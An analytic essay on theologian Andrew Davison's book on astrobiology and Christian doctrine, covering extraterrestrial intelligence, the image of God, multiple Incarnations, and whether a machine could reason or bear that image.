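# Andrew Davison on non-human intelligence: Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine and artificial intelligence

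## The book and its case for taking other minds seriously

Andrew Davison, an Anglican priest and theologian who first trained as a biochemist, has been Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford since September 2024. He has written about two kinds of non-human intelligence. In *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine* (2023), he works out what intelligent life on other planets would mean for Christian belief. In a separate series of papers, he applies scholastic philosophy to artificial intelligence. Scholasticism is a school of Christian thought built on Aristotle that began in the Middle Ages and continues today. Davison's main guide in the book is the best-known scholastic, the Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274).

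Davison earned a doctorate in biochemistry from Oxford in 2000 and one in theology from Cambridge in 2013, according to the University of Cambridge. His theology doctorate was on finitude in the medieval thinkers Aquinas and John Duns Scotus, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Andrew Davison*. He was ordained in 2003 and taught Christian doctrine in both cities before Cambridge appointed him in 2014 to its Starbridge post in theology and natural sciences, where he stayed for ten years.

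Davison's acknowledgements trace the book's foundations to the nine months he spent in 2016–17 at the Center of Theological Inquiry, a research institute in Princeton, New Jersey. He was there for a programme on the "societal implications of astrobiology". Astrobiology is the scientific study of the place of life in the universe. The acknowledgements name NASA and the John Templeton Foundation as the programme's funders. According to Religion Dispatches' *Should NASA Have Given $1.1 Million to a Theology Institute?*, Templeton gave $1.7 million on top of NASA's 2014 grant of $1.1 million. In December 2021 a story spread on social media that NASA had just hired 24 theologians to prepare for aliens. NASA told Snopes, for *Did NASA Fund Theological Research To Study How Humans Would React*, that it had funded part of the research some years earlier and had neither chosen nor employed the scholars.

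In *From the Author; Astrobiology and the Christian Doctrine*, Davison describes finding in Princeton five and a half centuries of theological remarks on extraterrestrial life, hardly any longer than a couple of pages. Of the eight writers he lists, from Nicholas of Cusa in the fifteenth century to Paul Tillich in the twentieth, only the Lutheran reformer Philip Melanchthon disliked the idea of such life. The others, he writes, "weren't worried enough about it to write more."

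### Counting planets and counting minds

Discoveries in astronomy prompted Davison to write a book on the subject. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced the discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star. Davison (2023) notes in his *Introduction* that by October 2021 one catalogue listed 4,846 planets outside the solar system.

He extrapolates from there. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, of which perhaps 4 per cent, or 4 billion, resemble the Sun. Recent estimates give each of these between 0.37 and 0.60 rocky planets at a temperature where surface water would be liquid. Taking a half as a round figure yields 2 billion Earth-like planets in our galaxy. Verrill (2024), in *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine*, a review by a Dominican friar at Oxford, picks out that number and sets beside it the roughly 200 billion galaxies in the observable universe. If our galaxy is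 about average, the sum is

2 × 10⁹ planets per galaxy × 2 × 10¹¹ galaxies = 4 × 10²⁰ planets,

or four hundred billion billion. The total is soft. A University of Cambridge report on Davison's project, written while he was still in Princeton, gave 10 billion billion, forty times fewer, and a newer count of galaxies that he mentions in a footnote would raise his own figure tenfold. He thinks the argument survives the loss of several orders of magnitude, and it probably does, as far as places for life are concerned.

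Davison has one piece of evidence on whether life starts in such places, which is how soon it appeared on Earth. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and its first half a billion years were marked by bombardment and volcanoes. Life appeared about 200 million years later. He takes this quick start as a hint that life is not too hard to get going, but grants that it is perilous to extrapolate from a single case.

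Intelligence is a further step beyond life, and knowing about planets doesn't tell us how often it arises. Davison expects it on only a small proportion of living worlds. Nobody knows that proportion or the fraction of suitable planets that have life, and the expected number of worlds with intelligent life depends heavily on both. If, for illustration, one suitable planet in a billion has life and one living planet in a billion has minds, the universe holds about 400 worlds with intelligent life. If each fraction is a hundred times smaller, the expected number falls to 0.04, which would make the Earth a fluke.

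Verrill adds a theological reason for doubt. Aquinas taught that God creates each human soul individually, so no natural process can produce a rational creature unaided. On that view, even if chemistry produced life on every planet, we still would not know whether God chose to make rational creatures there. Verrill also points out that, of Earth's 7.7 million animal species by his count, only ours and perhaps its closest relatives have had the kind of language that shows reason. This argument holds whatever one thinks about souls. The theological argument carries less weight with Davison, who is wary of Aquinas's claim that reason cannot arise naturally. Thomistica's *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine*, another review from admirers of Aquinas, quotes him as "reluctant to go down that road unnecessarily".

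The astronomy makes other minds a serious possibility but doesn't show that they exist. That is enough for Davison's purpose, since nearly everything in the book concerns what would follow if they do. He wants Christians to have thought the matter through before any discovery, which he says may come in ten years or never. He also hopes that considering familiar doctrines in an unfamiliar setting will help people see them afresh.

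### Aquinas as a place to start

The book has nineteen chapters in five parts. Part one, on creation, is about whether we should expect a universe made by God to contain much life. Part two covers revelation, including whether creatures elsewhere could know God as a Trinity. Part three covers human uniqueness and the image of God (*imago Dei*), the likeness to God that Genesis 1 ascribes to human beings. Part four, the longest, covers sin, salvation and Christ. Part five covers the end of the world and the life to come. According to Ward (2023), in *Book review*, this last part contains the only belief that Davison thinks needs much revision, which is that we are living in creation's last days.

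The terms "form" and "matter" recur throughout this discussion. Aristotle held that every physical thing is a union of the two. Matter is the stuff a thing is made of, and form is what makes it the kind of thing it is. Flesh and bone are the matter of a horse, and its form is whatever organises them into a living horse. Aquinas calls the form of a living thing its soul, so plants and horses have souls too. He does not mean a ghost inside the body. Davison's account of biological life follows this view.

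Davison calls himself a Thomist, a follower of Aquinas, and borrows a motto from the Anglican theologian Eric Mascall, who rejected "Thomas has spoken, the case is closed" in favour of "Thomas has spoken, the matter is begun". Aquinas, for example, thought there were no other worlds. Verrill attributes this mostly to Aquinas's astronomy, because he could not fit a second world into Aristotle's concentric heavenly spheres or see how it would belong to a single ordered whole. Davison can keep the theology without the spheres. He also draws on debates that were not about aliens, such as the Reformation quarrels over how Christ is present in the Lord's Supper. Those quarrels depended on how God the Son relates to the rest of creation once he has become human, which is very nearly the question that a second Incarnation would raise. In *Astrobiology and Challenges for Traditional Christian Doctrine*,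 the astronomer Grace Wolf-Chase (2024) questions whether so traditional a theology fits well with the scientific study of life in the universe.

Davison relies most on a distinction between three things one might say about an act of God. It may be possible, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction. It may be necessary, meaning that God's purpose could not be achieved without it. Or it may be fitting (Aquinas's word is *convenientia*, and Davison also says "suitable"), meaning that it suits God's character and purposes although God was free to do otherwise. For a parent who has promised to collect a child from school, turning up is necessary. Bringing the child's favourite coat on a cold day is fitting, because nobody required it but anyone who knows the parent would half expect it. In a 2018 paper, *Christian Systematic Theology and Life Elsewhere in the Universe*, Davison describes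 fitting acts as free yet consistent with God's nature, the natures of creatures, and what God intends for them.

Arguments from fittingness, which reason from what would suit a wise creator, are weaker than proofs and have been used to support opposite conclusions. Aquinas's teacher Albert the Great argued against other worlds on the grounds that the good of a whole lies in the relations among its parts, and separate worlds could have no dealings with one another. The astronomer Johannes Kepler argued for them, asking whether God had spent all his skill on a single globe. Fittingness can show that a belief coheres with the rest of Christian teaching, but it cannot establish what exists beyond Earth.

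### Angels, and the bottom of the universe

Davison gives two historical answers to the common assumption that discovering other minds, especially better ones, would damage Christianity.

The first is angels, to whom Davison devotes a chapter. Christians have always believed in these creatures without bodies whose intellects surpass ours. Verrill points out that in Christian teaching human beings are the lowest of the creatures that possess reason, with a whole hierarchy of "superintelligent beings" above them. Aquinas even held that angels outnumber material things. Anyone who believed that already thought humanity was outclassed and outnumbered, so superior intelligence in itself would not be a new idea. The parallel is limited, because angels have a place in the Bible and in the Christian story, whereas aliens are never mentioned. Davison replies that God, like a good teacher, fits revelation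 to its hearers and tells them what they need for their salvation, which did not include knowledge of life on other planets.

The second answer concerns Copernicus, who Davison thinks raised the Earth's position by moving it from the centre of the universe. In the ancient and medieval cosmos, the centre was the bottom, "the rubbish dump of the cosmos", where heavy and perishable things sank. The perfect heavens lay above, so placing the Earth among the planets lifted it into the sky. The usual account is that Copernicus humbled us by taking the Earth from the centre, and that aliens would complete the humbling. But if the centre was never a place of honour, human dignity must have rested on something other than location.

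That answers a bad historical analogy, but it does not by itself show that the existence of other intelligent beings would be harmless, because discovering them would differ from learning that our position had changed. Davison also needs his claim that human beings lose nothing by sharing the image of God. Surveys by Ted Peters and Julie Louise Froehlig, which he cites, give some evidence of how believers would react. Followers of several religions said they could cope with the discovery of alien life, while non-religious people overestimated how much it would trouble believers. However, the believers were predicting their own reactions to something that has not happened.

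### Law, sin and Incarnation elsewhere

The non-human rational creatures that interest Davison can "know, love, pursue the good" and stand in a personal relation to God. They would be subject to natural law, the moral order that Aquinas thought any rational being can recognise by reasoning. In his review for a journal of science and Christian faith, *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine* (2025), the philosopher Chris Barrigar complains that the book treats intelligence as the chief human property, when Christians ought to care more about finding creatures capable of selfless love. His point about emphasis is fair, though Davison includes love among these creatures' capacities from the start.

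In Christian teaching, the Fall is humanity's turning away from God, and Davison leaves open whether such creatures have fallen too. He thinks the frailty of bodies and the habits produced by evolution make a fall likely but not inevitable. A fallen species might be redeemed by what Christ did on Earth, by God becoming one of them, or in some other way. God might also become one of an unfallen species, even though it would not need redemption.

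The book is most contentious on whether the Incarnation, in which Christians believe God the Son became human in Jesus of Nazareth, could also happen on another planet. The Council of Chalcedon in 451 defined the Incarnation as one person with two natures, divine and human, so a further incarnation would mean the same person taking on a third. Davison (2023) observes in *Multiple Incarnations* that theologians largely rejected this idea until the twentieth century, and one modern paper he discusses, by Brian Hebblethwaite, has "impossibility" in its title. Davison thinks it possible, as Aquinas did. The argument depends on distinguishing the person from the nature. The person who takes flesh is divine and without limit, so becoming human does not use him up or stop him from taking another nature.

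Davison (2023), in *Responses to Sin*, argues that the one Incarnation in Jesus would be enough to redeem everyone everywhere. Aquinas says much the same in passing in his commentary on John's Gospel, where he writes that the grace of Christ suffices for the whole world, "and even for many worlds, if they existed".

In *Multiple Incarnations: Necessity and Suitability* (2023), Davison concludes that suitability points towards more than one Incarnation. On his account, Incarnation does more than repair the damage of sin. Barrigar's review lists three other gifts: it confers on a creature's nature the highest dignity God can give, shows God to that creature in person as one of its own kind, and opens the way to friendship with God. An unfallen species could receive all three, and a fallen species could be forgiven without an Incarnation and still miss them. Davison adds that when God acts fittingly,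 the manner of the act is part of the gift, so the minimum that would suffice is a poor guide to what God would do. Verrill reports Davison's view as a theory that the Son takes the nature of every intelligent species. The book is more guarded than that, and Davison disclaims any knowledge of what God would do in detail.

Verrill is unpersuaded, partly because he suspects that rational aliens would count as human. He also objects that many Incarnations would presumably mean many mothers of God, which seems to diminish Mary, whom Catholics honour as Queen of Heaven. Davison would either set the title aside or call Mary queen of redeemed humanity, much as Elizabeth II was his queen regardless of how other countries were governed. The Thomistica reviewer, also a Catholic, would keep the title but sees no reason why heaven should not have several queens.

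A broader worry is that many Incarnations would deny Jesus his place at the centre of the cosmos. Davison suggests that the universe might exist for the sake of all the Incarnations together. This keeps Christ at the centre, because the same divine Son would become incarnate each time, but it will not satisfy Christians who believe the centre has to be the man Jesus of Nazareth.

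## Human uniqueness and the image of God

Many Christians believe that human beings are unique because God made only them in his image. How much other intelligent life would threaten that belief depends on what "unique" means. Davison examines the word in a 2016 paper, *Human Uniqueness*.

Davison finds two senses of "unique" in the Oxford English Dictionary. In the older sense, which he calls unique as distinct, a unique thing is the only one of its kind. In the newer sense, which he calls unique as better, it stands apart because it is better. "Very unique" makes sense only in the newer sense, since nothing can be very much the only one of its kind. Davison jokes that Christian theology has often proposed "human very-uniqueness".

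To call something distinct is also to place it in a larger group. The platypus and the spiny anteaters are unique among mammals for laying eggs, and anyone who says so has granted that they are mammals. They are no better than horses for it, and horses are no less distinctively horses. Davison also uses the number 153, which equals the sum of the cubes of its digits:

1³ + 5³ + 3³ = 1 + 125 + 27 = 153

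He says that 1 is the only other number with this property, but 370, 371 and 407 have it too. This mistake doesn't affect his logical point that 153 is still a number, and an odd one, whatever singles it out.

Aristotle's definitions follow the same pattern. He defined a species by the wider class it belongs to (its genus) and the feature that distinguishes it within that class (its specific difference). The traditional definition of human beings is that they are rational animals. This definition combines the two senses of "unique", because reason both distinguishes humans from other animals and is the attribute people prize most. Another rational animal would therefore put both kinds of uniqueness in doubt.

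### Would intelligence evolve elsewhere?

Davison considers three ways in which human beings might still outrank all other life in the physical universe. Life might have begun only on Earth, it might be common but have become intelligent only here, or God might have given humans alone a spiritual awareness that evolution could not produce. The paper's main argument is against the second possibility, and it depends on a dispute between two palaeontologists.

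Stephen Jay Gould thought that accidents govern evolution. He argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could "replay the tape" of life's history from the same starting point, it would turn out radically differently. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* that replays would keep producing much the same features. His evidence is convergent evolution, in which different lineages independently evolve the same solution. The camera eye, with its lens, is a standard example. Biochemists can tell that such features arose separately because they are built from different genes and proteins in different lineages.

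Davison accepts part of each view, giving "Gould the details and Conway Morris the large scale". Our ten fingers and the colour of our eyes are accidents that another run of evolution would probably not repeat. He thinks creatures that perceive the world and respond to it reflectively are more likely to evolve again, because some degree of intelligence seems to have evolved separately in apes, dolphins and the crow family, and perhaps in octopuses. If intelligence has evolved several times on Earth, it would probably evolve elsewhere too, given abundant life.

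This evidence is weaker than it looks. Apes, crows and dolphins are all vertebrates and inherited the same basic brain plan from a common ancestor, so they are not three independent cases. Davison concedes in a footnote that convergence on Earth may depend on a path evolution took early on. Octopuses are better evidence, since their brains evolved largely separately from ours. But none of these animals has the kind of language that Verrill takes as the sign of reason. Convergence also does not make life itself more common, a point reflected in the subtitle of Conway Morris's book, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. At most, it follows that if complex animals are common, clever ones probably are too.

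The idea that God gave reason to humans by a special act is closest to official Catholic teaching. Davison objects that it resembles Intelligent Design, the movement that attributes to God's intervention the steps in evolution that science supposedly cannot explain. He notes that the theologian David Bentley Hart attacks Intelligent Design and then, in the same book, makes an exception for human reason. The comparison is a little unfair to Aquinas, who argued on philosophical grounds, rather than from a gap in biology, that understanding is not the work of a bodily organ. That argument needs its own answer, but Davison assumes that science can in principle fully explain how intelligence emerged.

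### Bodies and thought

Even if intelligence is common, ours may be distinct. If Gould is right about the details, bodies elsewhere will differ from ours by accident of history, and Davison argues that such differences would affect thought. He draws on embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on perceiving and acting with a particular kind of body. Mark Johnson, a pioneer of this view, argued in 1987 that people make sense of the world through patterns rooted in bodily experience. English speakers, for instance, say that prices rise and that they have grasped an idea. A creature without hands, floating in a deep ocean, might need other patterns.

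Davison draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life". Words get their meaning from what people do together. If reasoning depends on language, it depends in part on how a creature lives. Tools and institutions also shape reasoning. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that the mind extends beyond the skull. Davison's examples of thinking with the help of the world include slide rules, exchanges of letters and board meetings.

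Some of Davison's evidence is dated. He cites a 1991 book to support the point that attempts to give computers abstract knowledge showed how much human knowledge depends on practical know-how. Language models have since learned a great deal from text without having bodies. This makes it harder to say that all intelligence must work as ours does, though it does not refute the claim about humans.

How distinct we are also depends on how far bodies converge. Conway Morris has some evidence that walking on two legs is convergent, and the more aliens resembled us physically, the less reason we would have to expect their thinking to be strange. Davison (2023), in *Uniqueness, Convergence, and Embodied Cognition*, therefore leaves the degree of difference open. He also draws on Aquinas to develop the idea that rational animals everywhere belong to one category. Verrill suspects that rational aliens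 would count as human, which follows if "human" simply means "rational animal". Davison answers that the category could contain many biological species.

Being distinct from other creatures is no great honour, since earthworms are distinct too. Our distinctness shows what sort of creature we are, but human worth has to rest on something else. For Davison, it rests on the image of God.

### Image and vestige

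Aquinas argues in his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's *Question 93. The end or term of the production of man*) that an image is more than a likeness. Two eggs are alike, but neither is an image of the other, because neither is a copy. An image must also capture something characteristic of the original, as a coin does when it shows the shape of the king's head.

Everything resembles God a little just by existing. Living things resemble God more closely, because God lives. Creatures that understand come closest, and Aquinas reserves the word "image" for them. Everything else bears only a vestige, or trace, which points to its cause without showing what the cause is like. His examples are the tracks of an animal, the ashes of a fire and the devastation an army leaves behind.

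Aquinas finds the image of God only in the mind, and says that the rest of a human being bears a vestige of God, as other creatures do. This fits awkwardly with embodied cognition. If bodies shape thought as deeply as Davison believes, the body helps determine what the image is like in each species, even if understanding is what makes it an image.

On this account, human beings are the only material creatures known to bear the image of God. Angels, which are immaterial, also bear it, and generally more fully, because they understand better. Yet Aquinas allows that humans are more like God than angels are in some respects. One human being comes from another, as God the Son comes from God the Father in the Trinity, and the soul is wholly present in every part of the body, as God is present throughout the world.

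Davison wonders whether to take this further and say that a stone excels in solidity and an eagle in sharpness of sight. For Aquinas, such resemblances count towards the image of God only in a creature that already has understanding, since otherwise "even brute animals" would be in God's image. Davison's suggestion works better as a remark about vestiges. The suggestion makes it harder to rank all creatures on a single scale of likeness to God.

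### Why sharing the image would cost nothing

In 1914 the Methodist theologian Luther Tracy Townsend argued that other planets had no inhabitants. Ethos Institute's *Astrotheology* (2026), an essay from a Christian institute in Singapore, quotes his reason: if man is not the greatest of created things, the writers of the Bible "have misrepresented entirely man's relation to God and the universe". Davison (2023), in *Uniqueness and Sharing the Imago Dei*, replies that other advanced life would threaten our status only if bearing the image were a competitive matter. His argument runs as follows:

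1. Human worth rests on likeness to God.
2. Likeness is not competitive, so one creature's likeness to God does not reduce another's.
3. Therefore another bearer of the image would take nothing from human worth.

In a passage that Thomistica quotes, Davison asks why human value should shrink "just because other creatures share that upon which it rests". He also asks what we would have lost if dolphins turned out to have a rich religious and artistic life.

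The claim about likeness is hard to dispute. A good portrait does not become a worse likeness when someone paints another of the same sitter. Davison also defends the claim on the theological ground that the image is a gift. "What God gives freely on Earth, God may also give freely elsewhere," he writes, in a line that Barrigar's review quotes. According to the book's index, he cites on the same page Paul's question about what anyone has that they did not receive and James's statement that every perfect gift comes from God. Davison adds that because God is without limit, no finite copy could be complete, so the image need not be identical wherever it occurs. Creatures with different bodies and histories could each reflect something of God that the others do not.

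The first premise is the weak point, because some goods do lose value when others get them. If every runner in a race receives a gold medal, the medal no longer shows who won. Townsend thought of human worth in roughly this way, as a matter of being the greatest. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything Davison says about likeness and still feel demoted. Davison therefore needs to show that human worth never depended on being the greatest, and his earlier point about angels provides most of that argument.

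### What we are, what we do and how we relate

The argument so far treats the image of God as a resemblance, but theologians disagree about what the image is. Ethos Institute describes three main readings. Aquinas, followed by the reformers Martin Luther and John Calvin, located the image in what human beings are, above all in their reason. The twentieth-century theologians Karl Barth and Emil Brunner connected it with the capacity for relationship with God and one another. Others think it lies in what human beings do, because in Genesis 1 God gives them dominion over other creatures.

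Davison favours accepting all three and harmonising them. Intelligent aliens could plausibly qualify on each count. They might share our basic powers of mind. Thomistica reports that Davison expects intelligent life to converge on memory, intellect and will, in which Augustine saw a reflection of the Trinity. They could also care for their own planet on God's behalf. Finally, Davison's idea of a rational creature includes a relationship with God.

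Dominion, however, is harder to share than likeness to God. Two species that each had charge of the same planet could conflict, and their shared likeness to God would not settle which should yield. Davison's examples are mostly of creatures on separate worlds, where this difficulty does not arise. His premises show that a second species in God's image would not diminish human worth, but they leave open whether it would diminish human authority.

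Accepting all three readings helps answer a standard objection to the view that the image of God consists in reason. Ethos Institute asks whether a comatose patient who can no longer reason still bears the image, and whether a conscious machine would have to bear it too. Aquinas partly answers the question about the patient, because he places the image first of all in a natural aptitude for understanding and loving God, which every human mind has even if the person cannot use it. Because that aptitude includes love, it also partly answers Barrigar's complaint about the emphasis on intelligence. Someone who accepts the relational reading as well can add that the patient still stands in a relationship to God and to other people.

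### A calling for one species?

The argument is harder to defend against those who think that God gave the image to humanity alone. Moritz (2012), in *Chosen by God*, reads the image as a form of election, meaning God's choice of a people for a task, rather than as an ability of any kind. Genesis never names a feature that makes human beings the image of God, and its Hebrew phrase for a "living soul" covers animals as well as people. In his view, God chose human beings from among the animals, as he later chose Abraham from among the nations, to represent him to the rest of creation and to serve it.

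One advantage of this view is that infants and people with severe mental disabilities bear the image as fully as anyone, because it does not depend on ability. The view also does not imply that humans are superior, since God does not choose the elect for their merits. Finally, it gives a definite answer about other intelligent species. Moritz points out that *Homo sapiens* once shared the Earth with Neanderthals and other relatives, some of whom had culture, and he holds that God chose our species from among them. Davison's premises suggest instead that Neanderthals, if they could reason and know God, bore the image too.

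Ethos Institute finds Moritz's approach attractive because it avoids having to conclude that aliens bear the image merely because they are intelligent. Davison's combination of several readings does not rule out this approach. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, also offers what he calls a holistic account but still gives human beings a unique role in telling the story of God's dealings with them.

Davison does not answer Moritz by name, and Moritz does not appear in the book's index of authors. Davison's best reply starts from the idea that God's choice is a gift. If God chose humanity freely, and for no merit of its own, God could choose another species just as freely. Genesis does not mention any such choice, but this proves little, because Davison thinks God tells people what they need to know for their own salvation. A creature also needs some ability to hear a calling and carry it out. Moritz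 nearly grants this when he writes that God's relationship with humankind used capacities we share with other creatures. Reading the image of God as a role then leads back towards reading it as a set of powers, which aliens might have.

Moritz could answer that repeating the choice would change its meaning, since in the Bible God chooses one people for the sake of all the others rather than electing each nation separately. Moritz also thinks that election passes from parents to children. He cites Genesis 5:3, where Adam has a son, Seth, in his own image. Aliens would not be Adam's descendants. Davison cites the same verse in his discussion of non-competition, where it fits his argument too, because Adam lost nothing when Seth received the likeness.

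Distance makes a single calling harder to defend, though Davison does not use this argument against Moritz. Abraham's descendants lived among the nations they were meant to bless, but humanity can hardly serve creatures in other galaxies in the same way. Even a journey to the planet Proxima b, only 4.2 light years away, would take 6,300 years with current technology, by Ethos Institute's figures. Moritz might say that humanity serves these creatures through Christ, who took human flesh for the sake of the whole cosmos, but then Christ does most of the serving, not the human species.

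Humanity's having a calling is no reason to think that other species lack one, though this does not prove that God has given the image to any of them. Neither Davison's view nor Moritz's threatens human worth, but they differ about aliens. After a long enough conversation with them, Davison would have grounds for thinking that they bore God's image, while Moritz would still need to know whether God had chosen them.

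## Could reason exist in another kind of body, or in a machine?

Aquinas thought human beings were the only possible kind of rational animal. In chapter 9 of *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine*, Davison reworks Aquinas's argument to allow for rational animals beyond Earth. The chapter is about living creatures, but we can try applying parts of its argument to machines.

### One kind of rational animal

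Aquinas believed that angels receive their knowledge directly from God, whereas human beings start with none and acquire it through the senses. A human soul therefore needs a body that senses well. He thought that touch was the basis of the other senses, that a fine sense of touch required an even mixture of hot and cold, wet and dry, and that only the human body had this mixture. He added that people have reason and hands instead of claws and fur, and can use them to make whatever tools they need.

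Aquinas's physics is long obsolete, but his argument starts from what a mind has to do and works out what kind of body it needs. In a review for Thomistica, Brungardt quotes Davison's remark that this comes "surprisingly close to contemporary accounts" of embodied cognition and convergent evolution. Brungardt describes the human species on Aquinas's view as a bottleneck, because any organism that supports a mind has to be human.

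Davison makes room for other rational animals by distinguishing two senses of "species". A biological species is, roughly, a population with a common ancestry. A philosophical species, a sense in which Davison draws on the twentieth-century Thomist Charles De Koninck, is a kind of thing with a common definition. Human beings and clever octopuses from another planet would be two biological species but, as rational animals, one philosophical species. Davison therefore takes Aquinas to be denying that other rational animals would differ fundamentally from us, not that they could exist. Aquinas also saw humanity as a bridge between the angels and the physical world. Davison suggests that every rational animal would be of the "same fundamental bridging kind", and that the universe could contain several such bridges.

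This is a generous reading of Aquinas, who argued for one type of body as well as one type of mind. It works better as a revision of his view, keeping his idea that embodied minds have something basic in common but dropping the medieval chemistry he used to tie them to a single anatomy.

The repair depends on a further claim, that reason and consciousness are "formal" powers. This means that they belong to the way a creature is organised, and its material does not fully determine how they arise. The same powers, Davison writes, "could be realised in different material ways". The material must still be suitable. In Aquinas's example, a carpenter makes a saw from iron rather than glass, although glass is prettier, because a saw has to cut. Steel would also work, but wool would not.

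Philosophers of mind call a similar idea multiple realisability, and some use it to argue that computers could think. Davison uses it to argue that aliens could think, but his claim leaves open whether silicon is a suitable material for reason.

### Where reason comes from

Brungardt thinks Davison has neglected a part of Aquinas's thought that much of the rest depends on. For Aquinas, an animal sees with its eyes and remembers with its brain, but understanding has no organ. To understand what a cat is, a person has to grasp what all cats share, and Aquinas thought that no bodily organ, being one particular material thing, could grasp something universal. He concluded that a soul with this power cannot come from matter, so God has to create each one, and that such a soul can outlast the body because it can act without it.

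Davison is reluctant to go that far, and notes that many theologians today do not think the mind reasons independently of the brain. Brungardt replies that leaving their view unanswered endangers other beliefs, because the immaterial soul is one of the philosophical foundations of Aquinas's theology. He also asks whether reason in very different bodies would require different species of rational soul. If it would, Davison's idea that all rational animals are of a single kind becomes harder to defend.

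Davison's 2016 paper, *Human Uniqueness*, suggests how he might respond. In it he attributes the emergence of intelligence to general providence, meaning God's ordinary government of the world through natural causes, rather than to a special act. In a footnote he rejects the idea that God sets up a promising universe and gambles on its producing life, since that would make God just one thing among others. On this view, reason that arises naturally still comes from God. That addresses the fear that evolution leaves God with nothing to do, but not Aquinas's argument that no organ could grasp a universal. Davison would have to refute that argument or explain how nature could produce a power that needs no organ.

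Verrill objects that we cannot infer from the number of planets how many rational souls God has made. This objection also assumes that God creates each soul directly. Davison could accept that assumption and still reply by appealing to what it would be fitting for God to do. Aquinas did not think God ever left a living human being without a rational soul. If bodies equally suited to thought evolved elsewhere, it would be surprising if God gave none of them rational souls. This gives some reason to expect rational aliens wherever suitable bodies exist.

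### If aliens are human by definition

Davison is open to several Incarnations, and his explanation of the Bible's silence about them assumes that Incarnations elsewhere would be irrelevant to human salvation. Verrill's other objection is that this assumption conflicts with Davison's view that there is only one kind of rational animal. If a human being is by definition a rational animal, Verrill argues, then rational aliens are human. What an alien Messiah did to redeem them would then seem very relevant to human redemption, and the Bible's silence would need another explanation.

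Verrill expects Davison to deny that aliens would belong to the human species. Davison can do so by distinguishing biological from philosophical species, since aliens would not be *Homo sapiens*. But they would still meet the definition of humanity given by Aristotle's followers, so Davison has conceded that they belong in the same category as humans and is disputing only its name.

Davison's better answer is his view that the one Incarnation in Jesus would be enough for everyone everywhere. If so, people on Earth would not need anything that happened on another planet for their salvation, even if its inhabitants were human in the philosophical sense. Davison also treats an Incarnation as part of a particular history. In a passage that Thomistica quotes, he calls Mary the one from whom God took human flesh, and says that her role belongs to the Earth's story even if God "took a different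 sort of flesh elsewhere". People on Earth belong to the same human family as Jesus, which is a closer tie than fitting the same definition of "human".

Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that one divine person could take on two human natures, so he would not have found a second human Incarnation impossible. Verrill's objection therefore bears on whether further Incarnations fit with what Christians believe God has revealed, but it does not show that the idea contradicts itself.

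### Trying the argument on a machine

The book has little about machines. Its index lists artificial intelligence only on pages 65 and 66, in the chapter on life, a hundred pages before the discussion of rational animals. *Love is Universal*, a commentary on the book, starts with possible parallels between advanced AI and biological aliens. Davison (2024) replied to it and to three other commentators in *Angels and AI, immortality and heresy, hierarchies and love*. The argument below extends the book's premises, but Davison does not make it there. Suppose engineers built a machine that seemed to reason as well as we do and could discuss God with its makers.

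Davison's premise that likeness to God is not competitive applies easily to machines, because it does not depend on biology. If a machine bore the image of God, no human being would bear it any less. Sharing authority with a machine would be harder, because it would be here on Earth and might run power stations.

If different matter could realise the same powers, then being made of silicon rather than flesh would not in itself prevent a machine from thinking. This does not show that any particular machine has the right organisation. Having the same powers as someone who had died would also not make a machine that person. When asked about recreating a lost relative with AI, Davison called the result a "good imitation" and said that Christianity, Judaism and Islam teach the resurrection of the body, according to Westminster Abbey's *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2025).

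Other premises are about living things. Thomistica reports that Davison understands biological life as self-preservation or intentional self-movement. Computers do little to preserve themselves, since people supply the power and replace the parts. A machine that repaired itself and sought its own survival would come closer to being alive in this sense. Davison also uses the word "life" beyond biology, because he thinks God is more alive than anything else.

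Aristotle drew a deeper distinction between natural things, which have their own source of change, and artefacts, which do not. He remarked that if someone buried a wooden bed and it sprouted, the shoot would be wood and not another bed, because a carpenter had imposed the bed's shape on the wood. A Thomist can say that a computer's form is also imposed from outside, and deny that it is the kind of form that could be a soul. This objection would hold however capable computers became, but it applies less clearly to a machine that grew, maintained itself and changed its own workings.

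The machine would not be an animal, so it falls outside the group that Davison's chapter describes. That does not rule out its bearing the image of God, because angels bear it without being animals. But the machine would not be an angel either, since it would be a physical object that depended on its hardware to do anything, so if it reasoned, it would need its own category.

Davison's premise that a body shapes thought poses less difficulty for machine reason than it did in 2016, when he could point to the failure of twentieth-century attempts at "computer cognition". He opened a 2025 lecture with ChatGPT answering questions about the building of Westminster Abbey, and called this "pretty impressive". Engineers now also use language models to direct robots, so a model can have cameras and limbs. Robots ran in a Beijing half marathon in spring 2026. The remaining argument from embodiment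 is that a machine with a very different body, or none, would think differently from us. Davison says the same of aliens, but does not conclude that they could not think.

Davison's reluctance about the origin of reason also matters here. A strict Thomist can argue that engineers could not build a mind because nobody can make an immaterial soul out of matter. Someone who expects science to explain how reason arose from matter has given up that argument. He could still hold that only living matter can give rise to reason, but he would have to defend that claim.

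Even a strict Thomist cannot rule out that God might give a machine a soul. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, made this point in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He argued that parents do not make their children's souls, and that the builders of thinking machines would likewise be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Aquinas would answer that a soul needs suitable matter, which for a human soul means a living body with senses. The dispute is then about which materials are suitable, as in the example of the saw.

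### Would it bear the image?

Davison accepts three accounts of the image of God, which locate it in what human beings are, what they do and how they relate. A machine would fit the first account least well if that account depends on the power to understand.

In *Does AI Have a Soul?*, Lazzari (2025) argues that AI lacks genuine abstraction and intentionality. Abstraction is forming the general idea of a cat from particular cats, and intentionality is the capacity of thoughts to be about something. Modern followers of Aquinas often treat language as the clearest sign of a rational soul, which makes the case for a chatbot's soul stronger than it sounds. Anyone who says that a book is blue applies a general idea to a particular thing, and chatbots constantly write such sentences. Thomists reply that a sentence is evidence of understanding only if the speaker drew the idea from the world, as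 a child does when learning "blue" from blue things. A language model learns from patterns in how the word is used.

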